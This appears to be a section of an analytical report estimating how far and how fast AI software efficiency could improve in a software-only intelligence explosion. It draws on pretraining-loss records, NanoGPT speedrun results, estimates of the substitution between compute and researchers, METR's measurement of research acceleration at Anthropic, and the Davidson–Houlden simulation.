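In November 2026 OpenAI released a record of its progress since 2022. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should adopt pretraining loss as a shared measure of progress, partly so that they could agree on safety limits. The figures show the loss, also called log-perplexity, of OpenAI's models after pretraining alone, measured on a fixed sample of the company's code that the models had not seen. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the main values as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce major results in mathematics.

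*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out one internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times faster. Going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the first rate, but takes about one at the second. This is surprising under the standard scaling laws, because steady multiplication of compute should lower the loss by less each year as the loss nears its floor.

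Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, concludes that OpenAI had not reached the loss floor for its code. According to overfeed.news, the company expects further transformative capabilities at losses of 0.68 to 0.70. This rules out a ceiling at the level where its models had stood for almost three years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Within months, it was clear that this period of little change had not marked the limit.

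The record plots loss against date, not compute, so we can't tell from it how much of the fall in loss came from software. We can estimate the increase in effective compute using the rule from section 2, that the gap between the loss and its floor is proportional to compute to the power −0.154. The estimate depends on the floor, which nobody knows for OpenAI's code.

| Assumed floor | Effective compute needed to go from 0.91 to 0.76 | In OOMs |
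|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2-fold | 0.5 |
| 0.40 | 10-fold | 1.0 |
| 0.60 | 74-fold | 1.9 |
| 0.65 | 270-fold | 2.4 |

Section 3 put GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the largest run of December 2026 at about 1.6 × 10²⁷, which is 76 times as much. If compute had instead grown 4.5-fold a year from GPT-4's release in March 2023, the ratio would be about 280. More hardware could explain the entire fall in loss at a ratio of 76 if the floor is 0.60, and at a ratio of 280 even if the floor is 0.65. These numbers are only illustrations, because the exponent comes from web text in 2022 and OpenAI's budgets are secret, but they show that a large fall in loss can happen without a large gain in software.

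The sudden change of pace also has a mundane explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once, using computing capacity that was already available. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had similarly described the model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. On this account, the steep line combines a delayed improvement with a few rapid increases in scale, so its slope doesn't predict the pace of progress in the years ahead.

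It is also uncertain whether the early and late figures are comparable. After GPT-4, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, which affects the loss per token, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that it didn't correct for this. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts that, but adds that OpenAI admits the sample of code is small.

Progress outside pretraining doesn't appear in the record. Kaplan (2026) published a similar falling curve for Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and stressed that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which have about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the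 difference came from reinforcement learning.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured how fast models with published parameters improve when pretraining quality is held fixed. Among reasoning models with equally good pretraining, scores on an index of many benchmarks rose 52% as fast as the best scores overall, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. So about half of the recent progress in these models would have happened without better pretraining. Some of that half must come from compute, since reinforcement learning and long reasoning both use a lot of it.

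Capability indices show no acceleration to match the sevenfold one in OpenAI's loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers.

### Contests on fixed hardware

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that started in May 2024, fixes the hardware at eight Nvidia H100 chips. Entrants compete for the fastest time to train a language model to a loss of 3.28, about the level of the smallest GPT-2, on a set collection of web text.

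| Date | Record | Speedup since the start | In OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | | |
| January 2025 | 214 seconds | 13-fold | 1.1 |
| March 2026 | 86 seconds | 31-fold | 1.5 |
| Before 28 October 2026 | 39.9 seconds | 68-fold | 1.8 |
| 28 October 2026 | 6.7 seconds | 400-fold | 2.6 |

At first, entrants halved the time about every two months. From January 2025 to March 2026, halving it took nearly eleven months, and most records cut it by 1% or 2%. Then one entry cut the time by 41%, and *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) cut the remaining time by 83%, more than all the other records since January 2025 combined. Before these two entries, it would have been reasonable to suspect a limit near one minute, because progress had slowed on fixed hardware while dozens of capable people were still trying.

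Brunborg used the mostly idle ordinary processors alongside the AI chips to build a lookup table from 37 billion tokens of text, listing which tokens follow each short sequence. During training, the model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. The hints help most with text that recurs occasionally. On passages such as lines from *Moby-Dick*, which appear one to five times in the table's source text, loss fell from 3.4–4.6 to 0.03–0.19. But most of the total improvement came from more ordinary phrases, such as birthday wishes and advertisements.

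The slowdown had therefore reflected the approaches people were trying. But the sixfold gain in speed does not imply a similar gain in intelligence, because the contest rewards low loss on web text. A lookup table uses very little compute to predict phrases that somebody has already written, though it would do much less for a model that had to prove a theorem. Some of the gain also came from hardware and text that the budget allowed but earlier entrants had left unused.

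Speedrun records also measure time rather than FLOP. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* divides the savings from one period of 2025 into about 19 seconds from machine-learning ideas and 9 from engineering, such as faster code for common operations and better communication between chips. Such engineering gets more FLOP per second out of a chip without making each FLOP more useful. This helps developers, but the chip's maximum speed limits the gains. Under the strict definition, which fixes the number of FLOP, these gains don't count toward the ceiling.

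Hans Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, and Whitfill both used the contest to measure progress since OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019. Whitfill finds a 707-fold total speedup on fixed hardware and Gundlach a roughly 75-fold cost reduction, but both put the gain in useful work per FLOP at only 1.6-fold to 1.7-fold a year. Willison (2026) quotes a third figure from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who trained a model to GPT-2's standard for $73, compared with about $43,000 for OpenAI's original run. Cost therefore fell about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year, partly because of newer chips.

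Set beside the other estimates, these rates fit the pattern that scale-dependence predicts.

| Estimate | Size of training run | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Speedrun, per FLOP (Whitfill, Gundlach) | GPT-2 | 1.6 to 1.7-fold |
| Patel and Han | 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.9-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated | 10²³ FLOP | 2.2-fold |
| Epoch AI's language-model study | Many sizes | 2.5 to 2.8-fold |
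| Epoch AI's 2026 review, all of training | Frontier | 10-fold (2 to 50) |

The rows measure different things, and only the last includes post-training, so scale can't explain all of the difference between their rates. Still, the lowest rates come from the small, controlled comparisons, where growing hardware is least likely to inflate the result. With effort like that of the past decade, 6 orders of magnitude would take about 28 years at 1.65-fold a year, or 6 years at 10-fold a year.

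The speedrun measures downward gains, since the target stays the same and the time shrinks. A related contest, the NanoGPT Slowrun, comes closer to measuring upward gains. It limits entrants to 100 million tokens of text, and the lowest loss wins. Some tracks also set a time limit on a single machine with eight H100s, so every improvement on them is a better model from the same data and hardware. Winning entries on another track, which allows unlimited compute, show how much a model can learn from limited text, often by using far more operations on each token. As section 3 explained, that kind of efficiency doesn't raise the ceiling for a fixed compute budget.

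### Algorithms that reached their limits

Computer scientists were improving algorithms long before they trained neural networks, and in some older fields they know the ceiling. The clearest example is sorting. A program that sorts a million items by comparing pairs must make at least 18.49 million comparisons in the worst case, because fewer could not distinguish between all the possible orderings. The simplest method, which compares every item with every other, makes about 500 billion. Merge sort, which John von Neumann described in 1945, needs at most 18.95 million. This is 4.4 OOMs fewer than the simplest method and within 2.5% of the minimum.

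A program can avoid even this limit by sorting numbers by their digits instead of comparing them with one another. The matrix multiplication bound in section 2 has the same weakness.

Sherry and Thompson, in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), traced 113 families of algorithms through textbooks and over a thousand research papers. About half had improved little or not at all since their first algorithm, while 14% had improved enough to change what people could use them for. For moderately large problems, 30% to 43% of families had gained at least as much from better algorithms as from better hardware. A lack of improvement can mean that the first algorithm was already close to the best possible, as with merge sort, or that nobody has yet found a better one. The dates of past improvements can't distinguish these two cases, which is why theorists wanted a proof for matrix multiplication.

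Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found that in most of the fields it covered, including chess, Go and physics simulation, better algorithms had contributed about 50% to 100% as much to practical performance as better hardware. Programs that solve logic puzzles in an annual competition sped up by only 5% to 15% a year, while some programs for planning problems with whole-number variables doubled in speed each year. Grace warned that people tend to pick out examples of rapid progress after the fact because they are impressive.

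Linear programming, which finds the best plan under a set of limits such as budgets and capacities, is the most famous of those examples. The mathematician Martin Grötschel estimated that a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. Faster computers accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for 43,000, or 4.6 OOMs in 15 years. That is about the same as the total algorithmic gain for language models from 2012 to 2023, even though linear programming was already four decades old. A mature field can therefore still have a lot of room for improvement, although one benchmark problem is weak evidence about the average problem.

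Chess directly answers part of the question from section 1, where Russell and Subramanian could not say how good the best program for a personal computer of their time might be. Grace estimates that chess programs improved by around 50 Elo points a year for four decades, with about half of the gain coming from hardware. In 2020 a LessWrong user called hippke ran modern programs at the speeds of old machines. Stockfish, a leading chess program, played as well at the speed of a 1994 desktop computer as Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Better software had made up for about 2 OOMs less compute, so the desktop could have beaten the world champion with the right program. Chess programs built on neural networks did not scale down as well to old machines, and like the transformer, they help most when compute is plentiful.

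## Why progress might stop below the ceiling

A 1994 desktop computer could have played chess as well as Deep Blue, but nobody in 1994 had the right program. Programmers took about 25 more years to write it, and they had much faster machines to test their ideas on. The ceiling on software efficiency depends only on which programs are possible, but how close AI researchers get to it also depends on what they can find with the compute, data and time they have.

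In a search of this kind, each improvement usually takes more work than the last, until progress becomes too slow to matter. Software progress could stall this way many orders of magnitude below the ceiling, so an estimate of where an intelligence explosion would stop isn't necessarily an estimate of the ceiling.

### Researchers and experiments

AI researchers find better software largely by trial and error. They think of a change, train models with and without it, and keep it if it helps. Automation could give a lab the equivalent of a million researchers, but on fixed hardware they would have no more chips for experiments and would still have to wait for training runs to finish.

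How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Suppose a lab has 100 researchers who each have one idea a week, and enough compute to test 100 ideas a week. If nobody can tell a good idea from a bad one without testing it, 1,000 researchers will make no more progress than 100. Economists call such inputs complements, because each is useful only alongside the other. If careful reasoning can answer questions that would otherwise require an experiment, researchers and experiments are partial substitutes.

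The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how readily firms can replace one input with another. It is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when the ratio of their prices changes by 1%. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers, and labs respond by using 2% more compute per researcher, σ is 2. Inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If σ is zero, firms need them in fixed proportions.

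Growth models often combine the two inputs like this:

Pace of software progress = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

K is the compute for experiments and L is cognitive labour, human or AI. Both equal 1 today. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so as labour grows, the labour term shrinks toward zero and the pace levels off. The table shows the pace relative to today's when labour grows but compute stays fixed.

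| Cognitive labour | σ = 0.71 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 times | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | No limit |

The three columns are close together with ten times the labour but differ enormously with a million times. The larger increase is the one that matters for an intelligence explosion, and nobody has data on it.

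### What four labs bought

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI research from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Each of their 27 observations covered one lab in one year and included estimates of its headcount, wages, chip rental prices and training compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over the period, so they could examine how strongly the labs had responded.

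Measuring research compute in raw FLOP gave a σ of 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes. But researchers may learn little about a huge model by testing a tiny one, so a second estimate used the number of near-frontier experiments instead, calculated by dividing a lab's research compute by its training compute. This gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labs need researchers and frontier experiments in fixed proportions.

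The results conflict because a FLOP became cheaper while a frontier experiment became more expensive, as training runs grew faster than chip prices fell. The labs bought far more FLOP per researcher as the price dropped, as expected if compute and researchers are substitutes. But they apparently bought no fewer frontier experiments as these became more expensive, as expected if compute and researchers are complements.

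That second pattern comes largely from an assumption. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every lab and year, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This fixes the number of frontier experiments, however much compute each one needs. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make their frontier estimate badly wrong. The raw-compute estimate is also fragile. It fell to 0.89, slightly on the side of complements, when they calculated compute prices another way.

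In their model, a σ below 1 rules out a software-only explosion unless ideas get easier to find as software improves, in which case human researchers could cause one without help. They consider that implausible. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires only that the gains from additional research effort outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson discusses how to count the experiments a lab can run. An algorithm that doubles training efficiency lets a lab run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. It also improves the lab's best model, so the number of experiments near the frontier stays the same. Continued progress may depend on whether researchers can learn what they need from experiments that each use a shrinking fraction of the lab's compute.

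Davidson thinks automated researchers may be able to keep making progress with few near-frontier experiments. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run fewer of these experiments than it could ten years earlier, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. This is good evidence against a strict bottleneck from experiments, but weaker evidence against a mild one, because the number of researchers grew over the same period and some of the measured progress came from running older algorithms at larger scale. In Forethought's podcast, Tillman and Davidson also discuss what it would mean for automated researchers with small experiment budgets if the biggest breakthroughs work only in large models.

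### The one-OOM estimate

The best-known low estimate comes from Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who argued in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that a software-only explosion could stop after less than one order of magnitude of improvement. They took an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.7 from a study of labour and capital in US manufacturing, and said they knew of no good estimate for AI research.

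Among the software fields compared, AI had both the fastest growth in compute for experiments and the fastest software progress, each around three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter for progress. Programmers have also been automating parts of research for decades, first with software libraries and more recently with AI, without setting off an explosion of scientific progress.

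Davidson wasn't sure how they got from 0.7 to less than one OOM. He pointed to the maximum pace in the first column of the table, about six times today's. A fuller reconstruction also needs r, the returns to software research from section 1, with both labour and compute counted as research effort. If AI labour rises in proportion to software efficiency while compute stays fixed, progress accelerates only while r, multiplied by the percentage gain in pace from 1% more labour, is above 1.

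| Software gain so far | Gain in pace from 1% more labour (σ = 0.71) | r needed to keep accelerating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50% | 2.0 |
| 1 OOM | 0.28% | 3.5 |
| 2 OOMs | 0.14% | 7.3 |

If r is 3, for example, acceleration ends after a 5.7-fold gain, or 0.75 orders of magnitude. Erdil and Barnett's conclusion therefore follows from their elasticity unless r is above 3.5.

But software keeps improving after it stops accelerating. At a constant pace of research, each further OOM roughly doubles the total time spent so far if r is 3, and multiplies it by ten if r is 1. The one-OOM figure is an estimate of how long the feedback loop keeps accelerating, which is compatible with a ceiling 16 OOMs away, so it shouldn't be compared directly with Davidson and Houlden's 6 to 16 OOMs.

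Davidson gives several arguments against using 0.7 for σ. Economists estimate σ where the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around a new mix of inputs, and fast AI systems might reorganise in days or weeks. Researchers can also run smaller experiments, design them better and stop unpromising ones early, adjustments that have no close equivalent in a washing machine factory.

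His best reply is that manufacturing studies measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI progress would speed up sixfold if every researcher at a lab were as good as its best instead of its median. With a σ of 0.71, even unlimited labour can't speed it up that much. Either the eight were too optimistic, or σ is higher in AI research than in manufacturing, or the formula doesn't capture the effect of talent.

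Davidson guesses that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, which corresponds to a σ between 0.83 and 1. Limited compute would then do little to slow the first few OOMs of progress but could well stop the acceleration later. He puts the chance of gaining at least 5 OOMs of effective training compute within a year, without new hardware, at 10% to 40%.

Compute can also stop an explosion without imposing a maximum pace. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses a σ of 1 but gives compute about two-thirds of the weight. With that weighting, ten times as much labour raises the pace only 2.2-fold, and the returns to labour alone are a third of the returns to both inputs, which puts them below the threshold of 1. The paper proposes measuring these quantities directly, for instance by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets.

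Erdil's position had softened slightly by November 2026. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gave a 10% to 20% chance that, within three years, a feedback loop on fixed compute would run for many orders of magnitude before stopping. He thought the evidence didn't justify a higher probability. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the *AI 2027* scenario, put the chance above 50%.

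### Running out of human work to learn from

In Patel and Han's experiments, better data improved training efficiency more than better training methods did. Epoch AI also thinks that most software progress might be progress in data quality. Developers achieved much of the improvement in data quality by sorting through what people had already written and paying experts to produce more. AI systems in a closed data centre couldn't keep doing this indefinitely, because the stock of human work doesn't grow as they get smarter.

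Davidson answers this objection in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). He isn't worried about the amount of data, because better software achieves the same result with less compute and less data, and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment. He takes two other problems more seriously.

One problem is the quality of training examples. A company can currently pay former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations, or have an AI practise by rebuilding software that people wrote. Once an AI surpasses the best humans, it has nobody better to copy, so it must use scarce compute to construct better examples than any it has seen. The other problem is what Davidson calls a "paradigm tax". Today's models learned about the transformer from millions of tutorials, discussions and programs, and would have learned much less from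 the original paper alone. When an AI invents a replacement for the transformer, no such material will exist, so the AI may be worse at using its own invention than at using the old design.

Neither problem looks insurmountable. Setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it, so an AI can learn from its own successes. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* gives the example of AlphaZero, which mastered chess in four hours of training by playing enormous numbers of games. Checking whether a line of research is promising is much harder, and Davidson notes that far less data demonstrates good research judgement than good code.

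He would be surprised if data problems made a software explosion take more than twice as long, and he doesn't think they would stop it from accelerating. Suppose three successive improvements would take 12, 6 and 3 months without data problems. If data problems make each one take 50% longer, the improvements take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and each still takes half as long as the one before.

This works only if the handicap is the same at every step, and there is reason to doubt that. Forecasters estimate r from past progress, which includes the gains from human data. Patel and Han's figures attribute about two-thirds of the total gains, measured in doublings, to data. If those gains ran out and nothing replaced them, an r of 1.5 would fall to 0.5, and each improvement would take longer than the one before. That is the worst case, since AI systems could replace some of the gains with data of their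 own. Davidson also points out that data has been approaching the level of the best humans in many areas, and if progress there hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small. He makes a strong case that data limits won't halt progress, but whether they halt the acceleration depends on how much past progress came from human data that AI can't replace.

Software that excels at AI research may still lack the experience to do other jobs. Davidson expects its learning algorithms to work for those jobs too, much as AlphaZero's method worked for both chess and Go. He calculates that if 1,000 people in each job recorded their work for four months, an AI would have 300 years of experience per job. But those recordings would have to come from outside the data centre.

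### Naam's case for diminishing returns

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam thinks the feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself, whatever the ceiling. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger. In an ordinary feedback loop at a tenth to a fifth of the necessary strength, one doubling of software efficiency would lead to a further tenth to a fifth of a doubling, then to ever smaller gains, for a total of between 1.1 and 1.25 doublings, including the first.

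Naam argues that developers have had to increase their resources exponentially to maintain the pace of progress, and that ideas get harder to find as a field advances. Better AI may therefore be necessary just to prevent a slowdown. He also thinks rapid gains on benchmarks translate into much smaller gains in real work, partly because real research is harder than the tests. He still expects AI to improve extremely fast by the standards of other technologies.

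The economics writer Noah Smith, who published the essay, remained agnostic because the argument depends on many assumptions. One is that today's loop is a good guide to later ones. While people still do part of the research, they slow down the rest, so doubling AI ability speeds up the whole process less than it would after full automation. Naam's estimate also relies on what outsiders could measure in September 2026, when he saw no sign of runaway acceleration. He called for better data, and some became available six weeks later.

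### How much AI has sped up research at Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic, using internal data and about 15 interviews with employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures behind this estimate. Scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

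This speedup is larger than some well-informed people had expected. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Erdil and Barnett argued in 2025 that automating research work had brought only marginal benefits, and Naam argued in September 2026 that progress wasn't accelerating. The speedup makes both claims harder to maintain in Anthropic's case. However, much of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and the speedup might be smaller in messier work.

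METR's estimate is less useful for deciding between values of σ. Cotra (2026) works out its implications in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. If effective compute grows twice as fast while physical compute grows as before, software must be improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast. With a σ of 1 and equal weights, that takes a six- to ninefold increase in research labour. Cotra raises this to about tenfold because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's employees informally estimate that AI makes them about 12 times as productive.

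The manufacturing elasticity fits almost as well. A 2.5- to 3-fold faster pace takes 11 to 22 times as much labour with a σ of 0.71, and 8 to 12 times as much with a σ of 0.83. An informal estimate of 12 can't distinguish between these. The acceleration so far is in the range where the table's columns nearly agree, well below the maximum pace of 5.7 that Erdil and Barnett's figure implies. This acceleration would be evidence against an elasticity of 0.5, which caps the pace at twice the starting rate, provided that Anthropic hadn't also given its researchers more compute.

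Compute for experiments had probably grown. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but this doesn't rule out experiment compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, reasons that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more experiments. Using a formula of Greenblatt's in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is below 50%. For example, if labour and experiment compute grew by the same factor, labour would account for 55% of their combined effect, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

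Suppose that hardware and software contributed equally to Anthropic's growth in effective compute before AI began to help, and that software now improves three times as fast. Total growth is then twice the old rate, with three-quarters of it coming from software. If Anthropic could get no more chips from today, it would still progress at 1.5 times the old rate at first, minus whatever older algorithms had been gaining from increases in scale.

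Whether progress then sped up or slowed down would depend on r. Ideas would keep getting harder to find, and AI labour would have to make up for that without extra experiments. With Greenblatt's formula, progress would accelerate only if r, counting both inputs, were above 1.8. If compute had two-thirds of the weight, r would have to be above 3. r can't be inferred from one year of faster progress when labour and experiment compute both grew during that year. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but it was studying a company that was still adding compute, and Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

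## How the ceiling changes a software-only intelligence explosion

A ceiling on software affects both how far an intelligence explosion can go and how fast it gets. Davidson and Houlden's simulation, which Forethought published in 2025, combines both effects in four lines of code. It holds compute fixed and begins when AI has taken over all the research at an AI company. A little algebra explains most of the model's behaviour.

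### The four inputs

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up from automating research | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r, the returns to software research | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| p, the returns to parallel labour | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The distance to the ceiling ranges from 6 to 16 OOMs, as estimated in section 4. Effective training compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so Davidson and Houlden count each OOM as one year of AI progress. The simulation draws the four inputs independently. It draws the distance uniformly from its range and the other three inputs uniformly on a logarithmic scale, so r is as likely to fall between 0.4 and 1.2 as between 1.2 and 3.6.

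The initial speed-up compares software progress just after automation with progress from 2020 to 2024. Davidson and Houlden assume that AI replaces each researcher with 30 copies that think 30 times as fast, which makes 900 times as much labour. Five AI researchers given this scenario guessed, on average, that overall AI progress would become 5 times as fast. If software has accounted for half of that progress, software progress would become 10 times as fast. When the researchers estimated the sources of the gain separately, their answers implied a factor of 28. *AI 2027* bases its estimate of 21 on researchers' answers about how much a tenfold cut in compute would slow them down. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower central estimate of 8, since weaker AI systems would already have found many of the easiest improvements.

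The last input, p, is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the number of researchers doubles. If p is 0.3, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by 23%. Davidson and Houlden get 0.3 by multiplying 0.6, an allowance for researchers duplicating one another's work, by 0.5, the weight of labour relative to compute. They say in a note that they know of no good evidence for the value of p.

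### Where r comes from

Eth and Davidson explain the returns to research, r, with an imaginary AI that writes one paper a month. After two papers, its efficiency doubles, so the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, three times as many, the two AIs need three months and progress slows down. If it takes only three papers, 1.5 times as many, they need a month and a half and progress speeds up. Progress accelerates whenever each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before. If the work triples each time, r is 0.63, and if it grows by half, r is 1.7.

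Researchers estimate r for real software by comparing the growth of efficiency with the growth of research effort. Eth and Davidson put the recent doubling time of AI efficiency at about six months. This is a compromise between 8 months for training language models and 3.6 months for the cost of running them, though the second figure also reflects cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. They concluded that efficiency had probably grown faster than research effort, so r was probably above 1. But the underlying doubling times range from 25 days for a system that plays the video game Dota to 16 months for image recognition. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They fall on both sides of 1, with very wide margins of error, because the available measures of research effort and output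 are poor.

Davidson and Houlden start from Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision and adjust it five times.

| Step | Reason | r after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers | 1.4 |
| Better capabilities | Doubling training efficiency is worth about two doublings in the number of AI copies | 2.8 |
| Post-training | Fine-tuning, prompting and tools add further gains | 4 |
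| Experiments | Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Scale of hardware | Researchers no longer get bigger machines on which to look for new algorithms | 1.7 |
| Progress before automation | Returns fall as software approaches the ceiling | 1.2 |

Only the starting value of r is measured directly, and the adjustments to it are large enough to change whether progress is predicted to accelerate. To account for the scale of hardware, Davidson and Houlden multiply r by 9/16, the ratio of the two doubling times for image recognition in section 5. But researchers' fading interest in AlexNet may explain part of the gap between those doubling times. Without this adjustment, the final r would rise to about 2.1.

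The adjustment for capabilities may be too large. With the middle value of p, it implies that ten times as much effective training compute makes AI research 4 times as fast. Davidson later estimated only 2.2 times, based on a survey about the value of replacing typical researchers with top experts, and took this as a sign that he might have given too much weight to capability. The lower figure would bring r down to 1 or less, in which case progress wouldn't accelerate after the initial speed-up.

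The ceiling also affects r through the last adjustment. Davidson and Houlden assume that software is now about 10 OOMs below the ceiling and will improve by about 3 OOMs before full automation. If r falls in proportion to the distance left to the ceiling, it drops by 30%, from 1.7 to 1.2. But elsewhere they put the ceiling 6 to 16 OOMs above the automated researcher, or 9 to 19 OOMs above today's software. Under the same rule, r at automation would be 1.1 for the lowest ceiling, 1.3 for the middle one and 1.4 for the highest. The simulation leaves out this link, so it understates how much the ceiling matters.

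### One doubling at a time

In the simulation, each doubling of software changes the time that the next doubling takes:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

The exponent combines two opposing effects. Each doubling of software doubles the amount of AI labour, which multiplies the pace of research by 2^p, or 1.23 for the middle value of p. It also makes further improvements harder to find, which divides the pace by 2^(p/r), or 1.19 if r is 1.2. The pace therefore rises by only about 3.5% per doubling. An eightfold initial speed-up shortens the three-month doubling time in section 1 to about 11 days for the first doubling, and the second takes about 3% less time. If r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and the pace stays constant.

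To add a ceiling, Davidson and Houlden reduce r by the same amount after every doubling, so that it reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at r₀ and the ceiling is N doublings away, then after i doublings

r = r₀(1 − i/N)

These rules imply, without running the simulation, that acceleration ends when r falls to 1, after software has covered a fraction 1 − 1/r₀ of the distance to the ceiling, measured in OOMs. That fraction is one sixth if r₀ is 1.2 and 58% if r₀ is 2.4. With a ceiling 11 OOMs away, acceleration would therefore end after 1.8 OOMs and 6.4 OOMs, respectively.

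The other result is the highest speed that progress reaches. Each doubling multiplies the pace by 2^(p(1 − 1/r)). Adding up these exponents until r reaches 1, with an integral in place of the sum, gives

peak pace ÷ starting pace = 2^(pN(1 − 1/r₀ − ln(r₀)/r₀))

This formula requires converting years of AI progress into doublings of software. Software doubles four times a year and accounts for half of AI progress, so matching a year of progress from all sources with software alone takes eight doublings. The four doublings a year in the paper's notes are doublings of effective compute, each worth two doublings of software. The published results confirm the figure of eight. If the figure were four, even the most distant ceiling would allow only 64 doublings, or eight years of progress, yet 18% of the simulated explosions exceed ten years.

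Ceilings of 6, 11 and 16 years are therefore 48, 88 and 128 doublings away. The table shows what the rules imply with the middle values of p and the initial speed-up.

| | Ceiling at 6 years | 11 years | 16 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak pace relative to the start, r₀ = 1.2 | 1.2 times | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |
| Peak pace relative to the start, r₀ = 2.4 | 9 times | 55 times | 335 times |
| Progress in the first year, r₀ = 1.2 | 3.4 years | 4.4 years | 5.2 years |
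| Progress in the first year, r₀ = 2.4 | 5.8 years | 10.3 years | 14.7 years |

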